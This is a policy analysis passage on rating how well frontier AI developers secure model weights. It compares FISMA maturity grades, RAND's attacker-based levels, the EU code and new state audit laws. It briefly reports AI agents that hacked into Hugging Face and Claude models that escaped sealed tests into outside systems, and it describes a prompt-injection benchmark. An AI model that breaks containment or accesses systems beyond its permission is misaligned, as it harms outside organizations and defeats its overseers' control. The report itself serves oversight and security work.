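The public learns much less from CMMC than from the FISMA ratings. Contractors enter their results in the Supplier Performance Risk System, a Pentagon database that the public cannot search. Large contractors cannot look up their suppliers' results there either, so they have to ask the suppliers. CMMC was designed to help buyers judge whether a seller is secure enough, which does not require anyone else to see the results.

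But the penalties are much stronger. A firm can be legally liable for an inaccurate yearly affirmation because it is a statement to the government. Under the False Claims Act, a firm that knowingly submits false claims for payment can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, from a North Carolina center that helps businesses win military work, argues that the suspension makes enforcement depend more on accurate self-assessments.

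On 3 November 2026 the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the department alleged that they had submitted inaccurate security assessments, lacked required security plans for long periods, and stored sensitive files with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met federal standards. The department based its case on these alleged failures and did not claim that anyone had stolen data.

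The case also shows how slowly this kind of enforcement works. The alleged false claims ran from January 2018 to October 2024, and the public heard about the problem more than eight years after it started. Because the claims predate CMMC's first phase, the Justice Department needed a contract that set out security requirements to bring the case, but not the certification.

### RAND's levels for model weights

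CMMC's Level 3 mentions advanced attackers, but a firm reaches it by meeting 134 requirements. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the research organization RAND, instead defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so a thief who copies them can run the model without paying for its training and can remove its safeguards.

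| Level | Attacker the protection should stop | RAND's rough picture of the attacker's resources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
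| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The attacker's budget grows tenfold from SL1 to SL2 and from SL3 to SL4, but a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3 and from SL4 to SL5. Moving from SL2 to SL3 is therefore much harder than moving from SL1 to SL2, at least as measured by the attacker's budget.

According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report also identifies 38 ways to steal weights, estimates which attackers could use each one, and recommends preliminary security measures for every level. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. An assessor would probably check whether those measures are in place. To conclude that they would stop a given attacker, the assessor would still have to rely on the experts who matched measures to attackers.

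Tests can help more at the lower security levels than at the higher ones. A company could hire ten professionals to spend a few months trying to steal its weights. If they succeed, the company is not at SL3, but their failure wouldn't prove that it is, because another ten might have done better. Nobody can afford to simulate a billion-dollar operation by a foreign state, so a claim to have reached SL5 would have to rely mostly on argument.

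A security level can also become outdated even if the defenses stay the same. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If one person with $10,000 and a good model can do what used to take a team, protection that once earned SL3 may no longer qualify. Any published level would need a date and an updated assessment of what attackers can do.

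Nevo's essay proposes a national effort to reach SL5, and others have begun turning that level into requirements a builder could follow. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is the first revision of a standard for AI data centers. Its requirements are meant to suit the particular use, let staff work productively, and be adaptable over time.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) also extends RAND's own framework, applying five similar levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems and listing 44 ways to steal this knowledge. It is harder to protect than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. A company could therefore protect its weights well and still lose much of what makes them valuable. RAND calls the new framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive",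 so it describes levels of protection without telling companies which one to reach.

### What developers claim about themselves

AI companies do not publish the level they have reached on RAND's scale. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, notes this before giving a personal estimate. The companies do publish safety policies, and the 2025 versions from the three leading American developers each took a different approach.

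When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had put its "ASL-3" security standard into effect, mainly to protect against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. It described more than 100 controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to the model weights and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because weights are very large files, the limit slows a theft and gives staff time to notice it.

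Anthropic itself judged that it had met the standard. Earlier that month, it had amended the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to stop. The company may have had good reasons, since such insiders are among the hardest attackers to defend against. But the change shows that when companies grade themselves on which attackers they can stop, they can meet their target by excluding stronger attackers.

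Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels to recommend how much security developers should have when a model has a given dangerous ability. The recommendations ranged from around SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone build a weapon of mass destruction to SL4 for one that could automate AI research. They are not claims that Google DeepMind has reached those levels.

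OpenAI relied more on listed controls. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set out safeguards for models with "High" capability, including strict access management, several layers of defense and regular outside audits. The list shows what the company intends to do but not which attackers it expects to keep out.

Outside auditors check part of AI developers' security. Anthropic and OpenAI both advertise SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines whether a company's security controls worked as described over a period of months. Business customers can usually read such a report only after agreeing to keep it confidential. The reports mainly reassure customers that their data is safe, and a good one does not show that the company could stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model weights.

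Insiders are a real security concern. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI has since arrested. If the allegation is true, the discovery, like an agency's incident count, could reflect either good detection or weak defenses.

Several companies, including DeepSeek and Mistral, release model weights that anyone can download. Theft is not a concern for these models, so a low security level would not be a criticism, although the company may still have unreleased models to protect.

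### What the European code asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models adequately against cyberattack. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can sign to help show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it that year. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

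The code combines an attacker-based goal with listed controls. Each company must state which attackers its security should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. A March 2025 draft set a stricter minimum of RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. The final version lets companies write their own goal, which makes it easier to fit the goal to the model but harder to compare companies.

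The code calls for controls that include encryption, protection against insiders, and a secure register of every copy of the unreleased weights. The register deserves particular attention because many federal agencies lack a full list of their own systems.

Companies report to the Commission's AI Office in much more detail than to the public. They need to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and can remove sensitive details. The code does not produce a grade, so a reader who finds summaries from two companies has to work out which company is better protected.

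### Public scorecards

Outside groups publish grades. The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its Summer 2026 edition graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The Index is a weak guide to security. None of its six domains is devoted to security, although its web page says it rates companies on "key safety and security domains". The domains contain 37 indicators in all and cover risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. If one of the four indicators on safety frameworks concerned the protection of model weights, it would make up about 4 percent of the overall score, assuming that all domains counted equally and that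 the indicators within each domain did too. A company could therefore improve its security a great deal without changing its letter grade.

The letter grades also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI scored 2.28, just under the 2.3 that a C+ is worth. The Index appears to round down, so OpenAI got a C, one step lower than in the previous edition. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04.

Seven experts assign the grades using public documents and the companies' survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026 for this edition, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). They do not inspect the companies' computers. Five companies answered the survey for the Winter 2025 edition, which brought out some new information, Cumming (2025) reported for the institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. However, a company that describes its security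 well could look better than one with stronger defenses that it keeps quiet about.

Public documents are better evidence of what companies promise, and the Index's reviewers can use them to detect changes that a company might prefer not to advertise. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The same method could track changes to security standards, such as Anthropic's amendment on insiders.

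A newer scorecard tests models directly. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. One measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads. Within 15 attempts, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3 percent of the time. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it developed 12 related benchmarks with Nvidia. The results are more concrete than a panel's letter grade, but they measure how a model behaves in use, not how well its developer guards the weights.

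## Would a FISMA-style rating suit frontier AI developers?

A rating like the IGs' could show the public which AI developers neglect the security of their model weights or let it decline. It would be much worse at showing whether a developer could stop a capable thief, because an average over many controls can hide a single gap that a thief could use.

### The case for a rating

The argument for such a rating has four premises. It is analysis based on the federal experience, not a summary of any group's position.

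- Outsiders cannot see how well a developer protects its weights.
- Publishing the details would help attackers.
- A grade gives attackers little they can use.
- A public grade pushes the developer to improve.

Outsiders see very little beyond the policies that developers publish, though accidents reveal a little more. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes two accidents. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude models got out of supposedly sealed security tests and into other organizations' systems. In both cases, a developer failed to contain its own models. Protecting the weights from theft is a different task, although it probably depends on some of the same controls.

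Publishing detailed ratings would help attackers more at an AI developer than at a large federal agency. EPA OIG published the levels of all 25 metrics, but a large agency has so many systems that one low level does not reveal a particular target. If an AI developer received a Level 1 for controlling access to its model weights, attackers would learn that their main target was poorly protected. A developer's public grade would therefore have to be less detailed than the best federal reports, which would also make it harder for readers to check.

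A grade reveals less to attackers when more organizations share it. Most large agencies fail, so a failing grade singles out none of them. If only one of five developers failed, an attacker looking for a weak target could rule out the other four. This matters less for foreign intelligence services, which probably target every leading developer already and can learn more by probing than from a grade. A rater could also give the company 90 days to fix its worst gaps before publishing the grade, but the public would then learn about the danger later.

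The claim about pressure has the least support. HHS failed for at least seven years in a row without clear improvement. Companies, unlike agencies, have customers and investors who can leave. But customers mostly worry about their own data, while a stolen model with its safeguards removed could hurt people who never bought anything from the developer. Defense contractors pursued CMMC certification because buyers demanded it, so a grade for AI developers would probably work best if governments or large customers made it a condition of their contracts.

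Even if all four premises are true, the argument fails unless organizations with better grades are also better protected. There is little federal evidence that they are, and a maturity level can miss weaknesses like the passwords cracked at the Interior Department.

### A developer with one weak path

Suppose an auditor grades an imaginary company, Developer A, on 25 metrics, as many as IGs used in 2025 and 2026. The company is at Level 4 on 22 of them. It is at Level 1 on the three that govern access to its model weights: who may reach them, how those people prove their identity, and how much data they can move out. Its average is

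(22 × 4 + 3 × 1) / 25 = 3.64

An IG could reasonably call that effective, since OMB's own illustration treats a function at 3.6 as effective. IGs actually average the six functions, which is even kinder to Developer A. If the three weak metrics all belong to the protect function, which has eight, then protect averages 2.875 and the other five functions average 4:

(5 × 4 + 2.875) / 6 = 3.81

OMB's 2025 weighted pilot formula would also produce 3.81, because none of the metrics it counts more heavily concerns access. Developer A could raise its plain average to 4.00 without improving the protection of its model weights, by moving nine of its stronger metrics from Level 4 to Level 5.

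Rating companies by their lowest metric level would expose the problem, but it would also fail them for gaps that matter far less, as two more imaginary developers show.

| Developer | Metric levels | Average | Minimum | Minimum on access to weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Level 4 on 22, Level 1 on the three for access to weights | 3.64 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Level 4 on 24, Level 1 on planning for backups | 3.88 | 1 | 4 |
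| C | Level 3 on all 25 | 3.00 | 3 | 3 |

The average ranks A above C, and A and B have the same minimum. The last column ranks all three sensibly, but someone has to decide which metrics belong in it. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights would be a good starting point. It covers much more than three access controls, so the real column would include more metrics.

All these figures can understate security. A few careful engineers could guard the model weights well and still be at Level 1 because they had written nothing down.

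A pass/fail test against a named class of attacker avoids this problem. The auditor could hire a ten-person team to match the attackers in RAND's SL3 and have it try to steal a harmless file stored the same way as the weights. If the team gets the file, the developer fails, regardless of its average rating.

A failed attempt is much weaker evidence. Suppose teams of this kind would succeed against Developer A 30 percent of the time. One test would miss the weakness 70 percent of the time, and three in a row would all miss it 34 percent of the time (0.7³). The auditor would need nine failed attempts to bring the chance of missing it every time below 5 percent. A large developer could afford nine such tests, but its systems might change a lot before the last one ended.

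Auditors can save time by giving testers initial access, such as a working employee login. The test then shows what an intruder could do after getting in, but not how hard it is to get in.

### How AI developers differ from federal agencies

An AI developer has no IG, so outsiders get access only if the company agrees or a law requires it, as an Illinois law will from 2028. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic has compared its voluntary arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Unlike those banks, however, Anthropic chose who would evaluate it.

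There are also only a handful of frontier developers, compared with the 85 or so agencies that IGs rate. That is too few for researchers to tell whether ratings predict intrusions, and publishing totals without names would do little to conceal each company's rating. But a single team could grade every company, which would prevent contradictions like the opposite verdicts for Energy and Treasury.

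The group may also grow. The Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a handful exceed that today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. These are counts of models, and one company can train many.

A bad rating does an agency little harm, but it could lose a developer a contract or lower its share price. That gives the developer a reason to fix its security, but also a reason to look for a lenient auditor, which would make the rating harder to trust. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators who work inside a lab should have no other significant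 business with it. A public body could reduce the problem by assigning the auditor and collecting the fee from the company.

Federal agencies also face state attackers, as the SolarWinds intrusion showed, so this threat is a smaller difference between agencies and AI developers than it seems. A grade cannot prove that a developer would stop such attackers, but it can provide evidence that the developer would not, because a developer that cannot stop ten criminals will not stop a foreign intelligence service.

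AI developers' systems also change quickly. A company may add a data center, a new model and hundreds of employees between two annual audits. A maturity grade suits these conditions better than a checklist does, because a company at Level 4 keeps measuring its own controls between audits. A rater could require a new assessment after certain events, such as moving the model weights to a new provider.

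The last difference is that a company cannot take back stolen weights. FISMA counts recovery and protection equally, at one-sixth of the score each, but a backup cannot undo a theft. Agencies sometimes suffer permanent losses too, as when hackers took employees' fingerprints from OPM. But agencies can restore many of their other operations after an attack, so the recover function makes sense for most of their work. For model weights, a rater could drop that function or refuse to let it make up for weak protection.

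Even with these limits, a grade could reveal neglect, such as a company having no written policy on who may copy its weights. The difficulty of stopping foreign spies doesn't excuse that. Repeated grades could also reveal decline, for example if a developer fell from Level 4 to Level 2 after cutting its security staff. But the rater would have to keep the questions the same for longer than OMB usually has.

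### Who could do the rating, and under what power

Of these measures, only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo a security-related audit and publish something about the result. The table shows what the laws and the companies' announcements had established as of late 2026.

| Measure | Who chooses the assessor | Does it cover the security of weights? | What must the public get? | Start |
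| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Yes, for unreleased weights | A summary and a redacted report | 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The audited company | Only if state law requires the controls | No results | 2029 |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment | Not specifically | No results for individual companies | State must set its rules by 2028 |
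| White House accord | The developer | Not in its four commitments | Nothing | Signed September 2026 |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Possibly, as one of its practices | Depends on the evaluator | Began by October 2026 |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Not announced | Not announced | Contracts unfinished in October 2026 |

The Illinois requirements come from the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026. They apply to frontier model developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2028, each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer or modification by insiders and outsiders.

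Each year an independent third party must audit whether the company has complied. The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group like Accenture's with Anthropic would count.

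The audit resembles a FISMA evaluation, but instead of rating maturity, the auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Illinois act, including with the framework the company wrote for itself. A developer could therefore promise modest security, deliver it and get a good report. The act does require the framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards, which may discourage very weak promises. It also requires the auditor to have access to experts in the safety of frontier models, but not to experts in breaking into computer networks.

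Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The company redacts the report itself, whereas at federal agencies the evaluator usually decides what to publish. It may remove material to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow.

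The state is entitled only to a redacted report. The company must send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and either can request access only to a version with permitted redactions. By contrast, OMB sees an IG's level for every metric. However, the Illinois General Assembly exempted any unredacted copy held by the state from public records requests, so it seems to have expected officials to sometimes hold one.

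The duty to report incidents also has a gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign government secretly copied a model, the developer might never have to tell the state.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just large enough to be covered, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A public report of a serious failure might well hurt the company more than the fine.

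California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring AI developers to hire any. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). After that, only registered auditors may check the controls a company needs to comply with state law. They may not audit their own work, and they must tell the company about any material gaps in the evidence or access they had. The company does not have to publish the audit report.

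SB 813 has the state designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a designated organization must report each year on its methods, funding and governance, but not on how individual developers performed. A California State Senate press release calls the framework voluntary.

An early version of SB 813 would have given the grade more legal weight. Approved organizations would have certified models, and if a certified model caused harm and its developer was sued, the court would have begun by presuming that the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators removed both provisions. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognized standard is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

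The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has wider membership but less force. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results.

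The accord treats cybersecurity mainly as something a model might threaten. According to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies are to monitor their models' capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and ensure that the models do not hack other systems. The four commitments do not mention theft of model weights. The auditors' reports go to the board committee, not to the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no single testing method and no common auditor, so two companies' results might not be comparable. The signatories agreed to meet and develop standards, which could later cover protecting weights.

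The embedded evaluators get closer to daily work than most FISMA auditors do. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models.

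METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. This is better than silent redaction because readers learn when METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much. However, METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish.

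These terms could allow METR to examine how Anthropic protects its weights, but Reuters does not report a commitment to do so or to issue a grade. The terms came out of difficult negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

OpenAI had not announced its arrangements by then. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalizing contracts with assessors. Whoever is right, a rating depends on staff feeling free to talk to the rater, and Illinois auditors will depend on this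 too.

Other powers may follow. CNBC quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asking who will pay evaluators. A federal discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would partly answer this by requiring large developers to hire verification organizations, which the federal government would license and oversee, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Virginia has told officials to study a similar system.

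A federal order from June 2026 asks for a month of access to advanced models before release, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports. Testing a model does not show officials how well its developer guards it. A new federal task force must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due at about the start of February 2027.

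### Four designs compared

A rater could publish a maturity grade, a verdict on whether the developer could withstand a given class of attacker, a summary backed by a confidential annex, or a count of overdue repairs. The table illustrates what the public might learn from each about Developer A, the imaginary company with three weak metrics.

| Design | What the public might read | What it could miss |
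| --- | --- | --- |
| Maturity grade | "Average 3.64, effective" | The weak path to the weights |
| Verdict against an attacker class | "A ten-person team took the test file in May 2028" | Attackers stronger than the team |
| Public summary with a restricted annex | "Substantial compliance, with one serious weakness described in the annex" | How bad the weakness is |
| Overdue fixes | "Three serious weaknesses open, the oldest 240 days past its deadline" | Weaknesses that nobody has found |

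The maturity grade is the easiest to introduce, since accounting firms already know how to produce one. It would be most useful for tracking a company over time and least useful for judging how secure its model weights are, which is what people want to know. Publishing the lowest level on the relevant controls beside the average would fix much of this problem, but would also give attackers a better clue to the company's weaknesses.

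Rating whether a developer could withstand a given class of attacker is the right approach for amateurs and criminals. For the strongest states, the verdict would depend on expert argument, so the rater should state whether it came from testing or from judgment. Publishing a pass gives attackers little technical help, but the rater would have good reason to withhold a fail until the developer has made repairs.

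A restricted annex lets officials see what the public cannot, so it helps only if someone competent reads it and can act on it. That reader would also have to protect the annex, because a document listing weaknesses at every leading developer would be worth stealing. Illinois has the public part of this design but lacks the restricted part. A small amendment could provide restricted access by letting named state officials read the full report on the company's premises, which would avoid creating another copy.

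Counts of overdue fixes need the least judgment from the rater, and they would show neglect clearly. The OPM IG's count of systems running without an authorization was a warning of this kind, and it did not reveal how to break in. A developer could improve its count by setting generous deadlines or searching less thoroughly for problems. The rater should therefore set the deadlines and publish how many weaknesses testers found, so that a company does not look worse for searching thoroughly.

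California legislators considered something closer to a grade. One version of SB 813 would have created two sets of standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A system would have met the minimum set if it complied with the law, and the advanced set if it substantially exceeded the law's requirements and followed emerging best practices. The enacted law contains neither set. Two levels would have been even coarser than FISMA's five, but a company could not have reached the advanced level just by following its own policy.

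The argument over AB 1405 applies to most of these designs. According to Citizen Portal's unofficial summary of a hearing on the bill, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared registered AI auditors to financial auditors, who give the public a reason to trust a company's figures. Laura Bennett, speaking for the California Chamber of Commerce, called the bill premature. She said that AI auditing lacked objective standards and that a register without them would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. Neither speaker was discussing security ratings in particular.

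Bennett's worry is reasonable, and the federal experience partly supports it, since IGs have rated inconsistently even with a common scale. But waiting for finished standards may not produce them. Officials built the federal maturity scale only after years of yes/no audits had shown the limits of that approach. AI auditors could start by publishing counts of overdue fixes, which don't require agreement on what a developer must do to earn a Level 4 rating.
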